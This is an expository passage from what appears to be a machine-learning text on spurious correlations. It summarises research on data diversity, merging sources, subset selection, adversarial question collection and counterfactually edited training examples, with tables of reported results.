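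New sources are often the easiest data to get, but the team doesn't control what they do to the correlation. Random variation, as in ObjectNet's instructions to its photographers, weakens the correlation without anyone having to know which combinations are rare, though it suits kitchenware better than wild birds. Deliberate collection of the rare groups needs the fewest photographs, but somebody must first have named the spurious feature. The fourth choice is adversarial collection, in which people produce examples that a current model gets wrong. Every correctly labelled photograph that fools the background classifier belongs to a rare group, so in principle this method needs no list of suspects. (Reweighting the groups or generating new backgrounds can also weaken the correlation, without new photographs.)

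### How much the sources have to differ

A team with data from several sources can also look for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. Papers call a source, such as one hospital, an environment if the link between the spurious feature and the label is fixed within it. The search can succeed only if that link differs between environments.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, worked out how much it has to differ in a simplified model. The label depends only on the core features, and in environment e each spurious feature follows

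spurious feature = μₑ × label + noise

where μₑ is the strength of the link there. If every spurious feature has the same strength in all environments, it looks as stable as a core feature, and no amount of data can separate the two. Otherwise, the number of examples needed per environment grows in proportion to

k(d − k) / (E × γ²)

Here d is the number of features, k is the number of core features, E is the number of environments, and γ measures how far the spurious features shift between environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, while doubling their diversity γ cuts it to a quarter. The formula assumes that the environments differ in every spurious direction, which generally takes at least one more environment than there are spurious features. Problems with more structure can need fewer environments.

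Zhou and colleagues ran a synthetic test with four environments and 20 features, four of them core, and measured feature selection accuracy, the share of core features a method found. Raising the diversity parameter γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 0.20 to 1.00. Picking four features at random would also score 0.20 on average, so at low diversity the method did no better than chance. In a separate comparison, using ten times as many examples raised accuracy from 0.70 to 1.00. The two comparisons started from different accuracies, so they don't show whether diversity or extra data helps more.

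Their results on real images are less informative about diversity. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy under standard training rose from 68% in the "low diversity" version to 84% in the "high diversity" version. But the "high diversity" version also had a much weaker overall correlation between background and label, which should improve accuracy whether or not the environments differ from one another.

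Zhou and colleagues also propose a check that a team can run before paying for more data. The team computes each feature's correlation with the label in every environment and takes the range. With equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds, and of each background, the correlation between background and label is twice the match rate minus one. It would be 0.90 in the original photographs and 0.84 in the country where 92% match, so the range would be only 0.06. In photographs with random backgrounds the correlation would be zero, so comparing them with the originals would give a range of 0.90.

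They apply the check to a trained network's internal features and take the median range. If the median is small, they advise looking for more diverse environments before collecting more examples from similar ones. The median could be small even if one feature varies a lot, so the largest ranges seem worth checking too.

### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images, is the best-known evidence that varied data helps on real photographs. Most ImageNet classifiers lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a new ImageNet test set built almost the same way as the original, while CLIP lost about six. CLIP also had high effective robustness on sketches, artistic renditions and ObjectNet, where years of work on training methods had brought little improvement.

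CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, listed five possible causes and tried to eliminate them:

1. **The number of images.** Earlier studies had already ruled this out, because more data of the same kind moves a model along the line but not above it.
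2. **Learning from captions.** The researchers recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. They then trained one model on the captions and another on the class labels of the same images. Both fell on roughly the same line, far below CLIP.
3. **Text prompts at test time.** CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a duck". Over a hundred variations in wording gave no real gain. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, as mixing in random guesses would.
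4. **The contrastive loss.** This training objective pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart. Models trained with similar objectives on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness.
5. **The training distribution.** This was the cause left standing, and a further experiment supported it directly.

That experiment used YFCC, a set of about 15 million Flickr images. A CLIP model trained on the images and captions reached 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the OOD tests. The researchers then trained a network on the images alone and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of images whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the OOD tests, with similar effective robustness, although it had no language model. Captions had helped mainly by making it easy to assemble a varied set of images.

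Fang and colleagues' argument by elimination is convincing about captions but less convincing about what "diverse" means, because they compared only two image collections of their own and never measured diversity separately from the other differences between them. Their models were also far less accurate than CLIP. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) trained more accurate models on a 100-class problem and found that network design, model size, image resolution and the choice of classes could all affect robustness substantially.

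They also found that a narrow task doesn't need a huge dataset. An ordinary classifier trained on 2.4 million images chosen for those 100 classes was about as robust as a CLIP model of similar design trained on 400 million. Most of CLIP's images presumably had little to do with the 100 classes, so the comparison favours a team that already knows which classes it needs.

### Mixing sources

Adding variety by combining several sources did not give the best of each in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues trained CLIP models on six sources of images and text, including Flickr, Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock photo site Shutterstock. No source was best on every test. For example, Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and the Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet.

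They then mixed 7.5 million examples from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION, a collection from web pages. The resulting models fell on a line between those of the two sources, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million examples left the line in about the same place, so the extra data did not restore the robustness of the better source.

A mixture can still be a sensible compromise for someone who doesn't know which shift to expect. Otherwise, it's better to test the sources separately before pooling them. Nguyen and colleagues found that they could easily predict the result of pooling by training one model on each source and averaging the models' outputs. With equal weights, the averaged models fell on nearly the same line as a model trained on an equal mixture.

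All these tests measure how well models perform on new kinds of images. They don't show whether a model has stopped using a particular shortcut. Combining data from different sources can also create a new shortcut.

### How a second hospital can create a shortcut

Take two hospitals with 1,000 scans each. At hospital A 10% of the patients are sick, and at hospital B 90% are. Every scan carries a mark that identifies its hospital. A classifier that reads only the mark and answers "sick" for hospital B gets these results:

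| Group | Scans | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | 100 | 0% |
| Healthy, hospital A | 900 | 100% |
| Sick, hospital B | 900 | 100% |
| Healthy, hospital B | 100 | 0% |

A rule that uses only the hospital's mark is right on 1,800 of the 2,000 pooled scans, or 90%. The mark is useless within either hospital, because every scan there has the same one. Merging the two hospitals' scans created the shortcut, and a classifier trained on hospital A alone could not have learned it.

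Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels to test how often this happens. They trained a network on one collection, added a second, and measured worst-group accuracy over the sick and healthy patients of both. Including the added hospital in the test should have favoured the larger training set, but worst-group accuracy still fell in 47 of 108 settings (43%). When they held the total number of scans constant, it fell in 51% of settings.

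Real hospitals differ less than the two in the example. Pneumonia, for instance, appeared in 6.8% of the scans in one collection and 1.3% in another. But a network trained to identify the hospital still picked the right one out of four 73% of the time from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of the image. A simple classifier could also identify the hospital almost perfectly from the internal features of networks trained only to detect disease, even for hospitals those networks had never seen. It could identify the disease from those features only 70% to 80% of the time.

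The pattern of errors supports the shortcut explanation. In 37 of the 47 settings where the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy, accuracy rose on the patients whom the hospital rule classifies correctly and fell on the others. Compton and colleagues also note that in 44 of the 47, the worst group was one the hospital rule misclassifies. This is weaker evidence, since the same was true in 48 of the 61 settings where the second hospital did not lower worst-group accuracy.

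Adding data from a second hospital almost always improved results for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, but often worsened them for pneumonia, which is harder to see. For most diseases, the added data did more harm when the second hospital had a smaller share of sick patients. The classifiers were also weak to begin with. Median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%, so few of these models would have been fit for use with either training set.

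### What balancing did

The obvious remedy is to give both hospitals the same share of sick patients. Compton and colleagues kept the hospital with the higher share unchanged and discarded healthy scans from the other until the shares matched. In the example, hospital A would keep its 100 sick patients and only 11 of its 900 healthy ones. The mark would no longer predict the label, but the team would lose 889 scans.

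In the 47 bad cases, balancing beat the unbalanced mixture 45 times. Only 33 of those balanced mixtures also beat training on a single hospital. In the other 61 cases, balancing made things worse 26 times, probably because it discarded data. Over all settings, 27% of the balanced mixtures had lower worst-group accuracy than training on one hospital alone. That share was 16% when the researchers held the number of scans constant.

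A team that merges sources should train one model on a single source, one on both sources, and one on both after balancing, then compare them on every combination of source and label. Balancing helped most where the shares of sick patients differed most. If the team can find more sick patients at hospital A, adding their scans would balance the data without discarding any.

### Choosing which source to add

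Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, asked how to choose data sources before training on them. They predicted deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals, using 1,500 patients from each for training and 400 for testing. They measured AUC, the probability that a patient who died received a higher risk score than one who survived. Adding one hospital's records to the training data raised AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

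Their method for choosing works as follows:

1. Train a simple classifier to tell the candidate hospital's records from those of the hospital where the model will be used.
2. Average its estimated probability, over the candidate's records, that they come from the candidate. A value near 0.5 means that the two hospitals look alike, and a value near 1 means that they are easy to tell apart.
3. Add the candidates with the lowest scores first.

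At hospital 199, a model trained on the hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. Training on a mixture of data from all the hospitals left it at 0.842. These differences are small for a test set with perhaps 20 to 40 deaths. Across all pairs of hospitals, the score correlated only weakly (−0.30) with the change in AUC from training on another hospital's data, though differences in age, sex and race had no significant correlation with that change.

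The effect on patient subgroups was inconsistent. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83% at one hospital but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Shen and colleagues attribute this to small samples.

Their advice to add the most similar hospitals serves a different goal from Zhou and colleagues' advice to seek diverse ones. Data from similar hospitals helps a model that will be used only at one known hospital, where a local shortcut may even keep working, but it is unlikely to show which features would fail elsewhere. A team that plans to sell its classifier to other hospitals needs sources that differ in the suspected correlation, with enough sick and healthy patients from each.

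### Selecting a subset without losing the exceptions

A team with more data than it can train on has to decide what to leave out. Common methods score each example by how difficult it is for a preliminary model. If that model classifies photographs by their background, the easy ones are mostly those with the usual background for their label, so keeping them strengthens the shortcut.

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested such methods on ten datasets with known spurious features. The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 40% of the data. An example's difficulty score here is the size of the preliminary model's error on it.

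| Dataset | Random 40% | Easiest | Hardest | Random, with groups balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 30.2% | 74.6% | 83.3% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 58.9% | 79.0% | 38.3% | 71.1% |
| CivilComments | 77.4% | 43.2% | 63.0% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |

The Waterbirds result is as expected, but the other three rows show why difficulty is an unreliable guide. Across all ten datasets, choosing the hardest examples worked better than random selection on six, equally well on one and worse on three. Hard examples include mislabelled and bizarre images as well as images that break the shortcut, such as ducks on lawns. In very small subsets, the mislabelled and bizarre images dominate, and worst-group accuracy collapses even though the subset has the weakest correlation.

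Dharmasiri and colleagues suggest favouring difficult examples only if the subset is large enough to match or beat a random subset of the same size. Cleaning a dataset calls for the same caution, because a filter that removes examples the current model handles poorly may remove the few that contradict the model's shortcut.

### Asking people to fool a model

Adversarial collection deliberately looks for such examples. It became popular in language research around 2020. Studies found that models trained on the resulting data did better on other adversarial tests, but it was less clear whether they did better on other kinds of tests.

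In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned online workers to write ordinary questions, questions meant to fool BERT, or questions meant to fool ELECTRA. The workers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each, marking the answer in the text. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage, and those trying to fool a model got another 15 cents for each question it answered wrongly. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

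The researchers then trained three models on sets of equal size and tested them on questions from other sources. These are some of the results for RoBERTa, the strongest of the three, after training on about 11,300 questions. The figures are the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

| Test | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on a random sample of the attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
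|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier adversarial questions (against RoBERTa) | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP, arithmetic (also adversarial) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| BioASQ, biomedical questions | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA, news articles | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA, trivia | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

Training on adversarial data improved results on adversarial tests but mostly worsened them on other tests. BERT did significantly better on nine of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions rather than adversarial ones. Training on a random sample of the attempts to fool the model usually worked better than training on only the successful attempts.

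This may be because workers paid to fool BERT learned what it was good at and avoided it. Among 1,130 questions that fooled it, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 of the ordinary ones. Questions about people also became rarer, and questions that need arithmetic apparently became more common. The workers' questions covered some of the model's weak points but created a new imbalance.

When the questions were added to an existing training set of 23,100 instead of replacing it, the adversarial data matched the ordinary data on more of the tests. Kaushik and colleagues also suggest giving workers an existing question to edit until the model fails, which would limit how much the mix of topics can change. Their models are old, but workers would have much the same incentive to concentrate on a newer model's particular weaknesses.

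### Whether very large training sets end the problem

A model trained on billions of images has seen ducks on lawns. But most of the ducks it saw were probably still on water, and nobody can label every possible spurious feature in a collection of that size to check. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore started from a model's errors. Their benchmark, SpuriVerse, tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They built it in five steps:

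1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and kept the 11,225 that it got wrong.
2. GPT-4o proposed a spurious feature that might explain each error, which left 1,717 candidates. Human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the spurious feature and one without. A question about the weather might have a sunny scene with an umbrella and another with none.
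4. An image generator produced ten pictures of each scene, and people checked them.
5. The researchers kept a case if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

This left 124 correlations, each with its original question and ten synthetic images that contain the misleading feature. On the original questions, all 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, and the best reached 37.9%. On randomly chosen questions from the same benchmarks, the models scored between 64% and 85%.

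The low scores overstate the problem, because the researchers selected questions that GPT-4o had already answered wrongly, which almost guaranteed its own low score of 15.3%. The synthetic images are a somewhat fairer test, and the best model on them, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 51.5%. Some of the cases, such as mistaking a mannequin for a person, also look more like ordinary difficulty than shortcuts. The 194 accepted cases are under 2% of GPT-4o's errors, though such a strict filter surely missed others. The results show that web-scale training had not removed shortcuts from the models of early 2025, but they don't show how many of the models' mistakes shortcuts caused.

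Asking GPT-4o to describe misleading features before answering raised its score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning helped more. Yang and colleagues trained two smaller models on some of the correlations and tested them on others, so the models couldn't succeed by memorising that a particular correlation, such as the one between umbrellas and rain, was misleading.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: unseen correlations | Qwen: ordinary questions | Llama-3.2-11B: unseen correlations | Llama: ordinary questions |
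|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| Original questions | 45.6% | 81.4% | 59.2% | 66.5% |
| Synthetic images with the misleading feature | 78.4% | 67.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Those images plus ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% | 71.2% | 64.7% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a model can learn a general skill of ignoring shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. The gain on unseen correlations is large, even though each test used only about 25 original questions. But a model could also achieve this gain by learning to avoid whichever answer the picture suggests most strongly. That answer is always wrong in the synthetic training images but usually right in ordinary questions, which would explain the loss of 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions.

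In the bird example, a classifier trained only on the 50 photographs with the opposite background could likewise score 100% by reversing the old rule, but would then misclassify nearly every duck on a lake. Training needs to include both rare and common examples, in proportions that make the background uninformative.

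## Writing counterfactual training examples by hand

A team can also make the background uninformative by editing the photographs it already has. If it copied each of the thousand bird photographs and replaced only the bird with one of the other class, the originals would show 475 waterbirds and 25 landbirds on water, and the copies would reverse those numbers. Half the birds on water would then be waterbirds, so the background rule would do no better than chance. The weather, the camera angle and anything else the edit left unchanged would also be uninformative, even if nobody had thought of them as shortcuts.

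A counterfactual example is a copy of a training example that somebody has edited as little as possible so that its correct label changes. Researchers call the originals and the edited copies together counterfactually augmented data. Most of the evidence comes from text, which people can edit more easily than photographs.

### The editors' instructions

In 2020 Kaushik and colleagues hired online workers as editors. Each worker received a text, its label and a new target label, with three instructions:

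1. The new label must accurately describe the edited text.
2. The text must remain coherent.
3. Nothing should change unnecessarily.

The ban on unnecessary changes keeps the spurious features in place. To make a negative film review positive, for example, one editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. To make positive reviews negative, others added sarcastic quotation marks or changed "fantastic" to "supposed to be fantastic".

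The researchers left out the longest fifth of reviews from the film site IMDb, then sampled 2,500 of the rest, half of them positive. Two workers edited each review. Over four weeks the researchers read every edit, rejected about 2%, and kept one randomly chosen edit per review. This left 1,707 pairs of original and edited reviews for training and 488 for testing.

For natural language inference, the researchers started from 2,500 SNLI pairs. For each of the two labels a pair didn't have, workers wrote one version by editing only the hypothesis and another by editing only the premise, which gave four variants per pair. Three other workers checked each label. After the researchers discarded about 9% of the data, the training set had roughly 1,700 original pairs and 6,700 edited pairs.

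The researchers paid 65 cents per edit and 15 cents per check, and the whole study cost $10,778. In pilot tests, editing a review took about five minutes and editing a sentence took about four.

Two editors of the same review overlapped on only about a quarter of the places that either of them changed. The overlap was 42% in the shortest reviews and 16% in the longest. There are evidently many ways to reverse the verdict of a long review, and one editor uses only some of them.

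### Accuracy on originals and on edits

Kaushik and colleagues trained several models on the reviews. The table compares BERT with a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier that works from word counts. The figures are accuracy percentages.

| Training reviews | SVM on originals | SVM on edits | BERT on originals | BERT on edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
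| 1,700 edits | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 edits | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The word "horror" helps explain the SVM's scores. It was among the words the SVM counted most heavily as negative, and editors left it in place. If 80 of 100 reviews containing it are negative, their edited versions are 80 positive and 20 negative, and the two sets together have 100 of each. A model trained only on the edits learns to associate "horror" with positive reviews, which helps explain why it does so badly on originals. BERT lost far less accuracy, whether it trained on originals and was tested on edits or the reverse, perhaps because it had already seen much other text in which such associations didn't hold.

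Breaking the associations lowered both models' scores on original reviews by between one and two points, compared with training on 3,400 originals.

The edited test reviews favour models that trained on edits, since they come from the same editors following the same instructions. BERT could also tell an edited review from an original 77% of the time, so the editing leaves traces. (Researchers still use human edits as a test. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) and *iFlip* (2026) both use them to evaluate models that trained on AI-written edits.)

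Texts from other sources make a fairer test. BERT trained on originals and edits scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% on Twitter posts and 89.4% on Yelp reviews. When trained on the same number of texts, all originals, it scored 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3%.

In natural language inference, the edits reduced accuracy on ordinary examples more. BERT scored 73.5% on ordinary SNLI pairs after training on the mixture of originals and edits, compared with 77.8% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On pairs with edited premises, it scored 64.6% after training on the mixture, 44.6% after training on the 8,300 ordinary pairs, and only 54.3% even after training on 500,000 ordinary pairs. Editing premises discourages a classifier from predicting the label from the hypothesis alone, because the same hypothesis appears with all three labels.

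### Why edited pairs might work

Why would a model use genre at all, when the review gives its verdict in plain words? Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, answer with a small linear model. A hidden common cause produces a core feature and a spurious one, and only the core feature affects the label. If the model can measure the core feature exactly, linear regression gives the spurious feature no weight. If the measurement is noisy, the spurious feature carries extra information about the core one, so regression uses both. With noise variance v, and every other variance and coefficient set to 1, their formulas become

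weight on core feature = 3 / (3 + 2v)

weight on spurious feature = v / (3 + 2v)

Without noise, the core feature has a weight of 1 and the spurious feature has a weight of 0. At v = 3, each has a weight of one third. A network receives the exact words of a review, but the researchers argue that the imperfect features it learns from limited data have much the same effect as noisy measurement. Edited pairs break the link between the spurious feature and the label, so the spurious feature gets no weight however noisy the core feature is.

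They also give an anticausal version, in which the reviewer's opinion causes the words. The editor breaks the same link by writing the review that would have existed if the reviewer had held the opposite opinion and everything else had been the same.

The researchers call this analysis speculative, but it makes a prediction they could test. Noise in the words that editors changed should push a model towards spurious features, and so do the most damage on text from a new source. Noise in the other words should do less damage there, or even help. They replaced words in the original training reviews with random ones and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

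| Model | Words replaced | IMDb reviews | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Those the editors changed | about −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | All the others | about −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | Those the editors changed | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | All the others | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The SVM behaved as predicted. BERT fits the weaker version of the prediction, since noise in the other words still lowered its score by 13.6 points on Yelp. The pattern did not appear when the researchers used automatic measures of what a network attends to when choosing the words, so people's choices contained something that those measures did not capture.

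A similar experiment on inference pairs also suggested that the words people had marked as decisive matter more. This evidence is weaker because the researchers kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, so replacing those words often destroyed most of the text.

These experiments suggest that editors change words that matter in more than one setting. The method's success depends on whether editors change all the words that matter, which the experiments don't establish.

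### When editors change only some core features

In an example from Joshi and He, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor can make the hypothesis false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, the number of children is the same in both halves of every pair, so training treats it like a spurious feature.

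Their linear model makes this precise. As in the earlier calculation of how far a correlation has to shift, each feature follows the label y (+1 or −1, equally often) with independent normal noise of variance 1. Here the core features x_r and the spurious features x_s are lists of numbers:

x_r = y × μ_r + noise, x_s = y × μ_s + noise

Here μ_r and μ_s are the features' means when the label is +1. With unlimited data, least-squares regression gives the weights

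w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y)

Cov(x, y) contains the average product of each feature with the label, and Cov(x, x) contains the average product of each pair of features. Suppose μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, so the shortcut is as strong as all the core features together.

- **No edits.** Both kinds of feature go with the label, and the weights are μ_r/3 and μ_s/3. The model relies on the shortcut as much as on the core features.
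- **Complete edits.** The editor moves every core feature to the average of the opposite class, a shift of −2yμ_r, and leaves x_s alone. The average product of x_s with the label is +μ_s in the originals and −μ_s in the edits, so it cancels. The products of core with spurious features cancel in the same way. The weights become μ_r/2 and 0, which is the ideal model.
- **Incomplete edits.** The editor changes only some of the core features, with mean μ_e. The unedited ones now cancel just as x_s did and get no weight. The edited ones get the weight μ_e/(1 + a), where a is the squared length of μ_e. Since all the core features together have a squared length of 1, a is the share of the core signal that the editor changed.

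Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a model's output and the ideal model's, on test data where the shortcut has become pure noise. Without edits, the error is 1/6. They state that incomplete edits give a higher error than this when a is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77.

That threshold is too high, because the proof leaves out a term. It sets the average product of edited and unedited core features in the test data to zero, although both follow the label. With the term restored, the error from incomplete edits is

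(1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

which is greater than 1/6 when a is below 1/2. Accuracy gives the same threshold. It is Φ(√a) after incomplete edits and Φ(1/√2) without edits, where Φ again converts a probit into an accuracy.

| Share of the core signal edited (a) | Error | Accuracy when the shortcut is noise |
|---|---|---|
| No editing | 0.167 | 76.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.300 | 69.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 76.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.071 | 80.7% |
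| 1 | 0 | 84.1% |

A separate derivation supports the corrected figure. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the neglect of unedited core features "myopia", and compare classifiers by their angle to the ideal one. If s is the squared length of μ_s, and the other assumptions stay the same, their formulas favour editing when

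a > 1 / (1 + s)

When s = 1, the threshold is again one half. Editing a quarter of the core signal would be enough to break even against a shortcut three times as strong (s = 3), while a weak shortcut (s = 1/3) would require editing three quarters.

The exact thresholds are not reliable for a real dataset because they assume a linear model, unlimited data, independent noise, one edit for every original, edits that move examples exactly to the opposite class's average, and a test on which the shortcut is useless. The direction of the effect is more believable. Fan and colleagues suggest that it explains why edits help more with film reviews than with inference, since a review's sentiment depends on fewer core features and the editors probably change most of them.

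### Training on one type of edit

To look for the same effect in real data, Joshi and He grouped the edited SNLI pairs by type of edit, such as swapping single words, inserting words or replacing short phrases. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edited pairs of one type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 unedited pairs. The columns show accuracy on test pairs of each type, averaged over five runs.

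| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Quantities | Negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 76.8% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Word swaps | 79.7% | 68.6% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Insertions | 67.8% | 79.3% | 70.5% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1% | 76.4% | 75.3% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Of the models compared, the one trained on insertions scored highest on insertions and lowest on negations, where it fell 14 points below a model trained on the same amount of ordinary data. The negation test has only 80 examples, and the gap shrank to nine points when the researchers drew new samples of training data. But models trained on word swaps or insertions also did worse than the baseline on several of the larger tests. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest category, generalized best to other kinds of edits.

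Joshi and He found that accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they used more types of edit, even without more data. They started with insertions alone and added one type at a time, keeping the total at 1,400 examples. With all the types, accuracy was higher than after training on ordinary pairs.

The harm also depends on the share of edits in the training set. In another experiment, 700 of the 7,000 training examples were edits of one type. When those edits were insertions, the model scored the same on negations as one trained on ordinary pairs (77.3%), and slightly higher across all edit types (72.9% against 71.4%). The ordinary pairs presumably taught it the features that the editors had not changed.

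### Edited pairs against ordinary pairs

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa separately on the full edited set of 8,300 pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals from which the edits came. On the more varied texts of MultiNLI, training on the edited set gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the 8,300 ordinary pairs.

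They counted the distinct words and phrases in each set as a possible explanation:

| Training set | Words | Two-word phrases | Four-word phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 6,200 | 30,400 | 60,200 |
| 8,300 originals and edits | 4,800 | 21,600 | 42,500 |
| 1,700 originals | 3,500 | 13,000 | 21,500 |

Adding the edited examples doubled the number of distinct four-word phrases in the originals, but the combined set still had only 71% as many as the ordinary set. A small edit repeats most of the original text, so it adds less new language than a new example would. These counts are consistent with the accuracies, although Huang and colleagues did not vary phrase diversity separately from the editing.

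Models trained on the edited set did worse on the negation test than models trained on either of the other sets, including the originals alone. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which does not change the correct label. Joshi and He found that hypotheses with a negation word were labelled contradiction more often in the edited data than in the originals, which likely explains the result. On MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, a model trained on the edited data scored 55.7%, against 63.3% for one trained on ordinary pairs. Sentence pairs with many words in common were also more likely to be entailments in the edited data than in the originals, which strengthens the shortcut that HANS was built to expose.

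Editing balances only the words that editors leave alone. The words they add can bring back the habits of the original SNLI writers.

The comparison also depends on the amount of data and on the network. For inference, Joshi and He found that edits worked better than ordinary pairs up to about 2,000 examples and worse beyond that. On MultiNLI, BERT did about equally well with edits (60.2%) and without them (59.7%), but RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, did worse with edits (70.0%) than without them (73.8%).

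Fan and colleagues, by contrast, found that with training sets of equal size, edited examples generally beat ordinary data in both tasks, except for one small recurrent network on inference. For RoBERTa on inference, the negative finding seems better supported, because two groups obtained it independently, and Huang and colleagues used 20 runs per training set and five different samples of ordinary pairs.

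Even where edits raised the average, Fan and colleagues found that RoBERTa trained on edited film reviews tended to misclassify sentences whose meaning depends on their structure. It labelled "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style" as negative, while the model trained on the original reviews labelled it positive with almost complete confidence. Editors mostly change individual words, so training on their edits may lead a model to neglect sentence structure, which is a core feature.

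### What an edit costs

An edit that teaches less than a new example can still be worth buying if it is cheap enough. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, tested this on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. Workers added or removed up to four words so that the answer changed, and other workers checked the answers. If a new question costs 1 unit and an edit costs r units, then C groups of c questions, each with one original and c − 1 edits, cost

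budget = C × (1 + (c − 1) × r)

A team with a budget for 1,500 new questions could instead write groups of four, each with one new question and three edits of it. It would get 1,500 questions in total if an edit costs as much as a new question (r = 1), about 2,140 if an edit costs 60% as much (r = 0.6), and 3,000 if it costs a third as much (r = 1/3).

RoBERTa did better when trained with edited questions than with only new ones when r was 0.6 or less. At r = 1, where both training sets have the same number of questions, it did about equally well with either. The advantage therefore came mostly from having more questions, not from edited questions being better than new ones.

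Khashabi and colleagues paid about 20 cents per edited question and assumed that a new one would cost 60 cents, a cost ratio (r) of 1/3. At that ratio, they estimate gains of about 10% on questions edited by experts and 5% on questions from another dataset. These estimates depend on the assumed cost of a new question.

Editing existing text may not save time when creating examples for natural language inference. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection* (2020), Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues had professional annotators write three hypotheses per premise, either from scratch or by editing existing text. Both methods took three to four minutes per premise. The edited text had fewer words that gave away the label, but models trained on it did no better when fine-tuned for other language tasks.

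That is a little over a minute per hypothesis, compared with four minutes per edited sentence in the study by Kaushik and colleagues. The two times are only roughly comparable because the workers and instructions were different, but they suggest that making a careful minimal edit, which changes only what is necessary, could take longer than writing a new pair.

### What each comparison held equal

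Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different baselines:

| Task and model | What was equal | Result with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, BERT | Number of reviews | Better on three new sources |
| Inference, RoBERTa | Number of pairs | No better on MultiNLI, worse on negation |
| Inference, RoBERTa | Originals | Better on MultiNLI, worse on negation |
| Yes-or-no questions, RoBERTa | Number of questions | About equal |
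| Yes-or-no questions, RoBERTa | Money, at r = 1/3 | Better |

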